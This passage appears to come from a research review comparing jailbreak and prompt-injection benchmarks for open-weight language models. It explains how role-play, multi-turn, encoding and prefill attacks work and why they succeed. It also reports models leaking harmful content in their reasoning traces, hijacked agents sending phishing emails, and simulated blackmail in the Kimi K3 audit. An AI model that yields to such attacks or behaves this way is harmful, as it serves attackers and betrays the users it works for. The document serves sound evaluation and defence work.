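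The judge is a group of language models that scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and Enablement measures how much it helps someone carry the behaviour out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response that fully endorses a violent crime but gives no useful details therefore counts as unsafe, so the benchmark's unsafe-response rate doesn't measure how often an attacker gets usable help.

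Across all eight models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for direct requests to 18.65% under attack. The table gives the results for eight of the eleven hazards.

| Hazard | Change in points | Asked directly | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
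| Child sexual exploitation | +9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | +8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Suicide and self-harm | +1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven hazards | +7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The models refused direct requests about violent crimes and weapons most reliably, and the attacks raised the rates for these hazards most. Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazards are within eight percentage points of each other. The changes at the bottom are small partly because the models rarely refused those requests to begin with, so a jailbreak had few refusals to remove. The direct rates also come from only 192 responses per hazard (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three responses.

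The rate of unsafe responses depended more on the type of attack than on the type of hazard. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer inside a structured format 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small alterations to the text drew them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely more than asking directly. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models gave harmless responses to encoded requests only because they failed to decode them.

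### How a model can look safer under attack

The benchmark's main measure for a model is its Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = (safe-response rate when asked directly) − (safe-response rate under attack)

The gap is the number of percentage points by which a model's rate of safe responses falls under attack. A model that responds safely to 90% of direct requests and 80% of attacked ones has a gap of 10 points. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B had negative gaps, meaning they gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when asked directly.

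The overall increase from 11.08% to 18.65% comes almost entirely from the three smaller models. Their gaps averaged about 21 points, or 63 in total, while the gaps for all eight models averaged 7.57 points, or about 61 in total. The five larger models must therefore average roughly zero, so the overall increase is of little use to somebody choosing between current large models.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the negative gaps but say they can't tell from their data which are correct. The model may refuse because a prompt looks like a jailbreak, even though it would have answered the plain question. It may fail to understand a disguised request. Or it may give a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge fails to decode. The first would be a real defence, at least against attacks that look familiar. The second would disappear in a more capable model, and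 the third is a measurement error.

Averaging over the attacks can also produce a negative gap. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 10 of 100 requests when asked directly. One attack raises this to 50, while each of the other ten lowers it to 2 because the model detects the attack. The average under attack is (50 + 10 × 2) ÷ 11, or 6.4%, so the gap is −3.6 points. An attacker who knows which attack works will still get unsafe responses to half the requests. MLCommons withholds each model's results by type of attack, so outsiders can't check whether this happened with DeepSeek or Kimi.

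Noise may also account for some of it. Each model's direct rate is based on 264 responses, so a rate of 11% has a 95% interval of about 8% to 15%. The way the team chose the requests could also have raised the direct rate. They used the same kind of automated judge to identify which practice prompts had drawn unsafe responses, so prompts that tend to trigger false positives were more likely to be selected.

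False alarms are a serious problem in this benchmark. On human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, but the benchmark's unsafe rates are only 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses must therefore have been much harder to judge than those in the benchmark, perhaps because they contained fewer plain refusals, so their error rates can't be used to correct the results. The team says not to treat the unsafe-response rates as precise, and that responses to attacks are harder to judge than ordinary ones. If that added difficulty caused about eight more false alarms per 100 safe responses, it would account for the whole average rise.

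### One prompt against a whole conversation

MLCommons allows the attacker a single prompt. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models with both single prompts and conversations. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and ran the tests with one of those products. Their paper recommends that companies buy this kind of protection, so Cisco stood to gain from high attack success rates.

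The single-prompt test sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private database. In the conversation test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages and revised them based on the replies. The test covered 96 harmful goals and used five strategies, such as escalating slowly or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
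|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average attack success rate is 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations. The rise is very large for most models, but Chang and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as between twofold and tenfold. In their own table, it ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

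The extra turns may not have caused all of the difference, because the two tests used different requests and the attacker could adapt in only one of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, also judged whether its own attacks had worked. The paper warns that the scores may contain false positives and negatives but gives no error rates. To isolate the effect of the extra turns, Cisco would have needed to send the same 96 aims as single prompts and use the same judge for both tests.

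The number of conversations is also unclear. The paper reports 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model. But 96 aims with five strategies each already make 480, so 499 is probably the number for each model.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the developers' priorities. They argue that Meta, Mistral and Alibaba put capability first and leave safety to whoever deploys the model, while Google and OpenAI put more work into safeguards. Their evidence comes mostly from the developers' own documents. Meta says deployers are in control of safety, Mistral says its model has no moderation mechanisms, and Alibaba and DeepSeek don't discuss safety in their technical reports. The explanation fits OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has low attack success rates in both tests.

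It fits Gemma less well. Gemma 3 1B has the lowest conversation rate but the fourth-highest single-prompt rate. At one billion parameters, it is far smaller than the other seven models, so it may have lost track of long conversations before they reached anything harmful. To separate the effect of Google's safety training from that of the model's size, we would need a comparison of different sizes from the same family, which Cisco lists as future work.

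### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM

The widest gap between developers is in NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. CAISI calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested.

The US group consisted of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Only gpt-oss has open weights, and the 8% covers the whole group, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with another open-weight model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights, but this can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because the other models' weights aren't public.

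CAISI is not neutral, since the White House had directed it to evaluate Chinese models and NIST's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Still, its result is consistent with an earlier test. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the original DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked. The larger weakness of the CAISI result is that it depends on one technique. If that technique worked unusually well on DeepSeek's models, another might have produced a much smaller gap.

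In its 2026 test of GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the one that worked best on that model, so a developer no longer benefited from having blocked one particular prompt. GLM-5.2 complied with few of the 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, and CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. With only 30 requests, however, even a model that complied with none could have a true compliance rate as high as 11.6%. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

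CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each response contained. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's responses, so an attacker would often have learned more by asking directly. This resembles the negative Resilience Gaps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. CAISI is a different tester and used different requests and a different judge, so judging error alone is a less likely explanation for those gaps. Well-known jailbreaks may no longer be much use, on average, against some of the newer open-weight models.

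### When success is an action

All of these rates measure how often models produce harmful text. An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a code editor, can also take harmful actions, and it may carry out a harmful task even if it refuses the corresponding question.

GLM-5.2, for example, refused most of the 30 malicious cyber questions. CAISI then gave it ten agent tasks that required building a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model could send up to 300 messages per task and never refused. These tasks have no openly malicious purpose, and security researchers do such work legitimately, so it would be wrong to call this a 100% jailbreak rate. But an attacker who wants an exploit can leave out the malicious purpose and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

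CAISI has also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. In 2025, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions, and in a simulated environment some sent phishing emails or ran malware. In 2026, none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

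Hijacking differs from jailbreaking in that the agent's user is the victim rather than the attacker. A model can resist one and be weak against the other, so hijacking and jailbreak rates shouldn't go in the same column.

### Two public leaderboards

In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), it runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and reaches closed models through their developers' services, to simulate what a motivated person would encounter. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction.

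The Artificial Analysis index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, so it isn't an attack success rate. Refusing harmful requests gets more weight, but harmless requests count too because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. Four of the five components are existing public tests, including FORTRESS, for which Scale AI publishes separate scores for potentially harmful content and for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. A model could climb the index by answering more harmless questions while remaining just as easy to jailbreak, so the fifth component on its own is more useful for studying jailbreaks.

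Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to what red-teamers do. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models for prizes, and uses them as a source of attacks for its benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models, using both single prompts and conversations. They report the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. This was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both of which are closed models.

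The November 2026 competition included 24 models. The hardest to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and the easiest was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, where 11.4% did. The tracker's competition figures also show that skill is unevenly spread. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 red-teamers broke any model, and together they made 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts.

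The chance that a model fails at least once rises with the number of attempts, so a rate per attempt can look reassuringly low next to the rates from CAISI or Cisco. iAfrica reports that Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised 94.3% of the time in Gray Swan's separate test of hidden instructions, which allows up to 15 attacks. If a model has an 11.4% chance of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will fail at least once in 15 attempts 84% of the time. The two tests measure different things, but the number of attempts alone could explain much of the apparent gap between 11% and 94%.

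### Do the rankings agree?

These tests have few models in common, because each team tested the models that were current at the time. The table therefore compares model families and lists the exact version in each cell.

| Family | Chang and colleagues: single prompt, then conversation | CAISI, 2025 and 2026 | Maple and colleagues: Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 18%, 80% | R1-0528: 94%; V4: behind GLM-5.2 | V4-Pro: negative |
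| gpt-oss | 20b: 6%, 40% | In the US group that scored 8% | 120B: +3.3 |
| GLM | 4.5-Air: 7%, 48% | 5.2: ahead of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | Not tested |
| Kimi | Not tested | K2.6: behind GLM-5.2 | K2.6: negative |
| Gemma | 3 1B: 15%, 26% | Not tested | 4 31B: negative; 3N E4B: in the group averaging about +21 |
| Qwen | 3-32B: 13%, 86% | Not tested | 2.5 7B: in the group averaging about +21 |

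Two tests of DeepSeek V3.1 produced very different jailbreak success rates. NIST's CAISI calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in its 2025 evaluation, so V3.1 presumably complied with at least 94% of the requests under the common jailbreak. Within about two months, Cisco reported a success rate of 18% for single prompts on V3.1. Since the model was the same, the difference must come mainly from the tests. CAISI used one effective technique, while Cisco averaged over a database of mixed techniques, in which only 21 of the 1,024 prompts were what it calls complex jailbreaks.

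For the same reason, the DeepSeek results can't be compared over time. R1 failed every prompt in January 2025, V3.1 failed 18% of single prompts that November, and V4-Pro had a negative gap in 2026. DeepSeek may well have improved its safeguards, but the requests, attacks and judges changed between tests. Maple and colleagues give the same warning about their own benchmark, whose average gap fell from 19.8 points in the 2025 version to 7.57.

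Rankings within a test are more informative than the rates, and two of them are fairly consistent across tests. GLM resisted attacks better than DeepSeek in both tests that included the two families, even though the model versions, attacks and testers were different. gpt-oss had low attack success rates in both of Cisco's tests and was in the group that did well in CAISI's. Differences in how the developers train their models most likely explain both results.

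A smaller gap in the MLCommons results doesn't mean a model is safer under attack, so the second of these can hold even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 have smaller gaps than GPT-OSS 120B. The gap is the change in a model's unsafe-response rate when it is attacked. A model whose rate rises from 1% to 4.3% has a gap of 3.3 points, and one whose rate falls from 15% to 12% has a gap of −3, yet the first is much safer under attack. To rank models by safety, one should compare their unsafe-response rates under attack and use the gap only to see how much the attacks contributed.

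The developer alone is a poor predictor of a model's results. Google made both Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, and Gemma 3N E4B, one of the small models that did badly as a group. Size and generation may matter as much as the developer, but eight models are too few to separate the effects of the three.

### What fixed attacks miss

The MLCommons and CAISI jailbreak tests use attacks written before testing began, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 defences, in which fixed attacks often succeeded close to 0% of the time and adaptive ones more than 90% of the time against most defences. The cloud company Ubicloud found a similar pattern when it compared three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's lead was much larger against an automated attacker that could adapt than on fixed tests. In some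 cases, the open-weight models refused in the visible answer but wrote the forbidden content in their reasoning, which the fixed tests didn't grade.

The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which looks slightly safer under the MLCommons attacks than without them, yet FAR.AI's red-teamers reached far higher success rates on it. The two results are compatible because MLCommons measures the average effect of known attacks, while a red-teamer needs only one attack that works.

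Developers can also train against known attacks, and Maple and colleagues expect them to increasingly teach models to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak. That would lower jailbreak success rates on every benchmark in this section and stop people who copy old prompts from the internet, but it may do little against prompts in an unfamiliar style. The team may add a test that distinguishes refusals triggered by a prompt's form from those triggered by the harmful request inside it.

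These benchmarks also let the attacker control only the prompts or, in the agent tests, the material the agent reads. CAISI describes its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who hosts it can remove its refusals.

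## Whether reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak

The models in a shared benchmark differ in size, age and safety training, so the results can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In theory, reasoning could make a model harder or easier to jailbreak.

Reasoning could make a model harder to jailbreak by giving it a chance to notice that a request is harmful before it answers. OpenAI tested this on its closed o1 models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In one experiment, forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and the model was clearly most vulnerable at the lowest level.

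It could hurt because longer reasoning gives the attacker more text to influence and the model more chances to write something harmful. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, express the second point as a formula. If every token of the reasoning has at least a probability p of being harmful, then a trace (the written-out reasoning) of L tokens contains a harmful one with a probability of at least

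1 − (1 − p)^L

The chance that a trace contains something harmful grows with its length, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If the probability p that each token is harmful is one in 10,000, a trace of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing something harmful and a trace of 16,000 tokens has an 80% chance. This calculation is weak because it assumes that p never gets close to zero. A model that has recognised a harmful request and decided to refuse may keep writing for a long time at almost no risk.

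Even if reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak, it could make a successful jailbreak more dangerous, because the attacker gets answers from a more capable model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much capability Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, lost when jailbroken with extended thinking on. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks, the loss was about five percentage points or less on four of five capability tests, and 24 points on the fifth.

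### Three pairs of similar models

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared three open-weight reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 35 automated attack tests and sampled each one three times per model. The attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53% on the others.

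| Attack category | Probes | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Control codes that hijack a terminal | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

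The reasoning models did worse in the first four categories and better in the last three. Their overall lead of three points depends on the mix of attacks, because nearly half the probes are role-play. If each category counted equally, the reasoning models would do slightly worse than the others, with a jailbreak success rate of 45.1% against 44.4%.

The reasoning models were much better at refusing openly malicious requests for malware and web scripts, but worse at resisting the three kinds of prompt designed to get past refusals. Reasoning may help a model recognise plain harm while also giving a clever prompt more ways to mislead it. But the two largest reversals are each based on a single probe. The results for the automated search are all multiples of 1/27, so each model probably gave 27 responses, and DeepSeek-V3's 3.7% would be a single success. R1's 81.5% on the same probe is still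 far higher. In the Llama pair, however, the success rate fell from 48.1% without reasoning to 25.9% with it.

The models in each pair also differ in ways other than reasoning. Different companies trained the two Llama models, which aren't the same size, and the non-reasoning Qwen model specialises in code. It complied with 88.6% of malware requests, perhaps because its training made it more likely to write programs on request, while QwQ complied with 61.7%. The DeepSeek pair, the best matched of the three, showed a similar drop, from 89.5% for V3 to 64.2% for R1, so the coding specialism can't fully explain the difference. But DeepSeek could have given R1 different safety training from V3, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of reasoning.

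### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some open-weight models can answer with or without reasoning. When a tester changes this setting in one model, the weights stay the same, so differences in size, training data or safety training can't explain the result. The tester can also compare the two modes request by request.

Most published tests use Qwen3. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of it on about 1,640 harmful requests, mostly direct ones. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 adversarial prompts on three sizes, and *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested two much larger models on 96 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of final answers that were unsafe.

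| Model | Prompts | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mostly direct | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mostly direct | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mostly direct | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mostly direct | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adversarial | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Adversarial | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Adversarial | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jailbreaks | 56.2% | 63.5% |
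| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jailbreaks | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Reasoning raised the rate in eight of the nine rows, but some of the differences are too small to rely on. In the direct test, the 8B result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0535). In the last two rows, the difference is seven prompts for Qwen3-235B and nine for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The effect on a single model also varies widely between studies. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate by 1.7 points in one test and 6 in another. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered the model's safety score by almost 24 points, from 75.6% to 52.0%, and lowered the score of Huawei's Pangu 7B from 99.8% to 75.0%. These tests used different prompts and judges, so no single number gives the effect of reasoning on Qwen3-8B.

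*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for part of the Qwen3 family, which it tested on 1,128 harmful requests of graded severity. With reasoning, the smallest model became riskier, but the mid-sized ones refused more often and gave less usable answers. At 235 billion parameters, reasoning increased the risk again, which agrees with FlagEval. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the largest model's tendency to treat harmful requests as legitimate, but this mostly describes its answers rather than explaining them, and one model of that size is weak evidence for a rule about scale.

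Whether reasoning is on or off may matter much less to a persistent attacker. Latif and colleagues also rewrote the requests in 20 styles. With the most effective style for each model, the four Qwen3 models complied 98–99% of the time with reasoning and 93–95% without it.

These tests don't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which used the same switch on Qwen3-32B, notes that the switch also changes the output format, the number of tokens available and where the model stops. Turning reasoning off doesn't remove all of it either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics test with reasoning off, against about 11,400 with it on. The tests therefore compare more reasoning with less, and may understate its effect.

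Switching reasoning on and off in one model also can't show what reasoning training does, because both modes use the same trained weights. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer test, since its developers trained an ordinary and a reasoning version from the same base model. Latif and colleagues found that the ordinary version answered 3.9% of requests unsafely on one benchmark, compared with 7.6% for the reasoning version. On another benchmark, the rates were 9.8% and 15.3%. The two versions had different training data and objectives, though, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of both modes in one model.

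### Three changes at once in the Kimi K3 audit

A comparison within one model can still mislead if the tester changes something else along with the reasoning. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026, Anzen Research) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in two configurations.

| | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Moonshot | Together, an independent host |
| Filter | On | None |
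| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |

The run with reasoning on also went through Moonshot's filter, which was so aggressive that 93.1% of harmless questions from a biology test got empty responses. Comparing the runs by reasoning setting alone would therefore make Kimi K3 look far safer with reasoning on. Agarwal recognises that the filter explains the refusals, but he attributes the differences in honesty and blackmail to the reasoning channel, which his design can't support. To test that, he would have needed a third run using the downloaded weights on the second host with reasoning on. If blackmail stayed near 25% in that run, reasoning couldn't be the cause.

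The audit also reports a jailbreak score of 0.048 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, close to GPT-4o's 0.053. It doesn't give the configuration, so it's unclear whether the low score is due to the model or the filter.

### Changing the amount of reasoning

Testers can also vary how long a model reasons. Wu and colleagues set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens for 12 open-weight models, including Qwen3 and the DeepSeek R1 series. They cut the reasoning off at the limit and made the model continue if it stopped early.

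Longer reasoning helped models resist prompt injection, which uses hidden text meant to redirect the model. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Longer reasoning hardly changed how often models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helped against injection because the test gave the models an explicit rule to apply, whereas it is often ambiguous whether a request is harmful.

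Results for the adjustable effort settings are similar. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), the success rates of three jailbreaks on gpt-oss barely changed between low, medium and high effort. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested prompt injection on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Terra, and a single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. These changes are small compared with the differences between models in the shared benchmarks.

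Attacks that target a model's reasoning can reverse any small benefit that reasoning provides. In *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, Nolan (2025) reports one such attack whose success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attack resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. This could explain the mixed results if the models that benefited from reasoning had better safety training than those that didn't, but the tests above didn't measure how robust each model's training had made it.

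A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found models doing this, sometimes because they decided that the purpose was educational. Gao and colleagues found that models often recognised the intent behind requests about cyberattacks, yet gave some of their most usable answers to those requests. Still, across their 19 models, those that recognised intent more often gave less risky answers (rank correlation −0.95), so recognising intent seems helpful but not sufficient.

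A harmful request is also harder to notice when the attacker doesn't state the aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered fragments of a harmful objective through a long text and found that models refused it less reliably than an explicit request. Two versions of a small DeepSeek model with extra safety training did better, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

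### Are more capable models harder to break?

If reasoning protected models by helping them understand requests better, one might expect more capable models to be more robust in general. The largest test of this is a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, and about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

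The researchers compared the success of these attacks with each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a limited correlation. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores much better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly more robust. Reasoning improved robustness marginally in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and practically not at all in o3-mini.

Davies (2025) showed the same data in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, and described a positive but undramatic trend. Davies did not give an R² in the talk, but the written summary gives 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. With about 20 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.65, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship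 to a fairly strong one.

Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to targeted investment by companies, partly because the time his team needed to break a model rose far more than capability could explain. He mentions separate classifiers around the model and extra training for robustness. Downloaded weights include the effects of the extra training but not the classifiers.

The competition mostly covered closed models, and many of its attacks hid instructions in material that agents read, so it's only indirect evidence about jailbreaks of open-weight models. Within one family, size can matter more. Qwen3's overall safety score from Gao and colleagues, where 100 is best, rises from 37 at 0.6 billion parameters to 76 at 30 billion, then falls to 54 at 235 billion.

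### Harmful reasoning before a refusal

A reasoning model sometimes works out an answer and then declines to give it, as in the detective-novel test. *TRACE* (2026) includes a case in which Qwen3-8B's reasoning outlined detailed ways to evade a drug test, but the model then refused the request. Testers have to decide whether such a case counts as a success for the attacker.

Latif and colleagues define three scoring rules. Under the first, the judge scores only the final answer. Under the second, the judge scores the reasoning trace and the answer separately, and the response counts as unsafe if either one is. Under the third, the judge scores the whole output at once.

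Reasoning raised Qwen3's unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points when only final answers counted, and by 5.2 to 13.4 points when unsafe reasoning traces counted too. Some of the difference between these increases is built into the scoring, because a model with reasoning off has no trace to judge. Counting traces also gives the judge two chances to flag safe text as unsafe, one on the trace and one on the answer.

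Wu and colleagues found that final answers to harmful requests were about equally safe at every reasoning budget, but the safety of the reasoning traces fell by 20 to 40 points as the budget grew. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that longer reasoning makes no difference to safety or that it makes a model much less safe, depending on whether the answers or the traces are scored.

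For open-weight models, there is a strong case for counting harmful content in the reasoning trace as a successful jailbreak. Companies with closed models usually hide the trace, but someone running a model locally can read it, and instructions are just as useful there as in the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that this depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who hijacks an agent needs it to act, so they gain little from harmful reasoning that the agent never carries out.

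A trace can also mention harm without helping anyone, as when a model restates the request or explains why it is dangerous before refusing. Counting such traces as jailbreaks would penalise careful deliberation. Latif and colleagues told their judge to treat such reasoning as safe and to count only substantive help. With that restriction, the fairest practice is to report success rates both for final answers alone and with traces included, since the first allows comparison with closed models and the second shows what a local user can obtain.

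Automated judges are less reliable on long outputs, however. In a separate test of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, the judge labeled the final answer unsafe but the whole output safe in 41 of 1,600 responses, a contradiction because the output includes the answer. For texts over 6,000 characters, the judges also received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000, so they could miss harmful content in the middle of a long trace. *HarmThoughts* (2026) found that automated judges did much worse when they had to identify specific harmful steps within the reasoning.

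Some reasoning models run out of tokens before they reach an answer. VibeThinker-3B finished only 765 of 1,200 responses on one benchmark, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. The unsafe rate is 18.3% of finished answers but 11.7% of all requests, and using the lower rate would wrongly count the 435 unfinished responses as refusals.

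## Tests in which the attacker controls inference or changes the weights

Most of the tests so far let the attacker write only prompts, so they understate what someone with the weights can do. For example, Cisco's prompt attacks on the gpt-oss models had low success rates, but researchers at FAR.AI got the models to give harmful answers to at least 99% of requests by using prefill to control how the output began.

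Prefill works because a language model chooses each token on the basis of the request and everything already in the answer. For a request x, the first token comes from the probabilities

P(y₁ | x)

Safety training often works by making a refusal the likeliest opening. With prefill, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, and the model's own writing starts from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

In a prefill test, the model continues an answer that has already begun to help, so it is much less likely to refuse. Suppose a model opens 99% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, but breaks off only 10% of the time once it has begun to help. The success rate for the same weights will be about 1% in a prompt-only test and 90% in a prefill test.

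### FAR.AI's prefill test on 50 models

In February 2026, FAR.AI published the largest study of prefill, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). The researchers tested 50 models from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They prepared 23 kinds of prefill for every request, with five variants of each, so each model gave 115 responses per request, or 20,585 in all.

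Two models judged every response. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much it would help an attacker from 0 to 5, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or harmless. The researchers counted a response as a success only if the first judge rated it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. They didn't give either judge the prefill, so harmful material in the attacker's own text didn't count.

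The researchers report one success rate for the best single strategy, with five tries per request, and another for any strategy, with all 115 tries. For a baseline, they sent each request 115 times without a prefill, split the responses into 23 groups of five, and computed the same two rates.

| Model | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Over 90% | Close to 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | Over 90% | Close to 100% |
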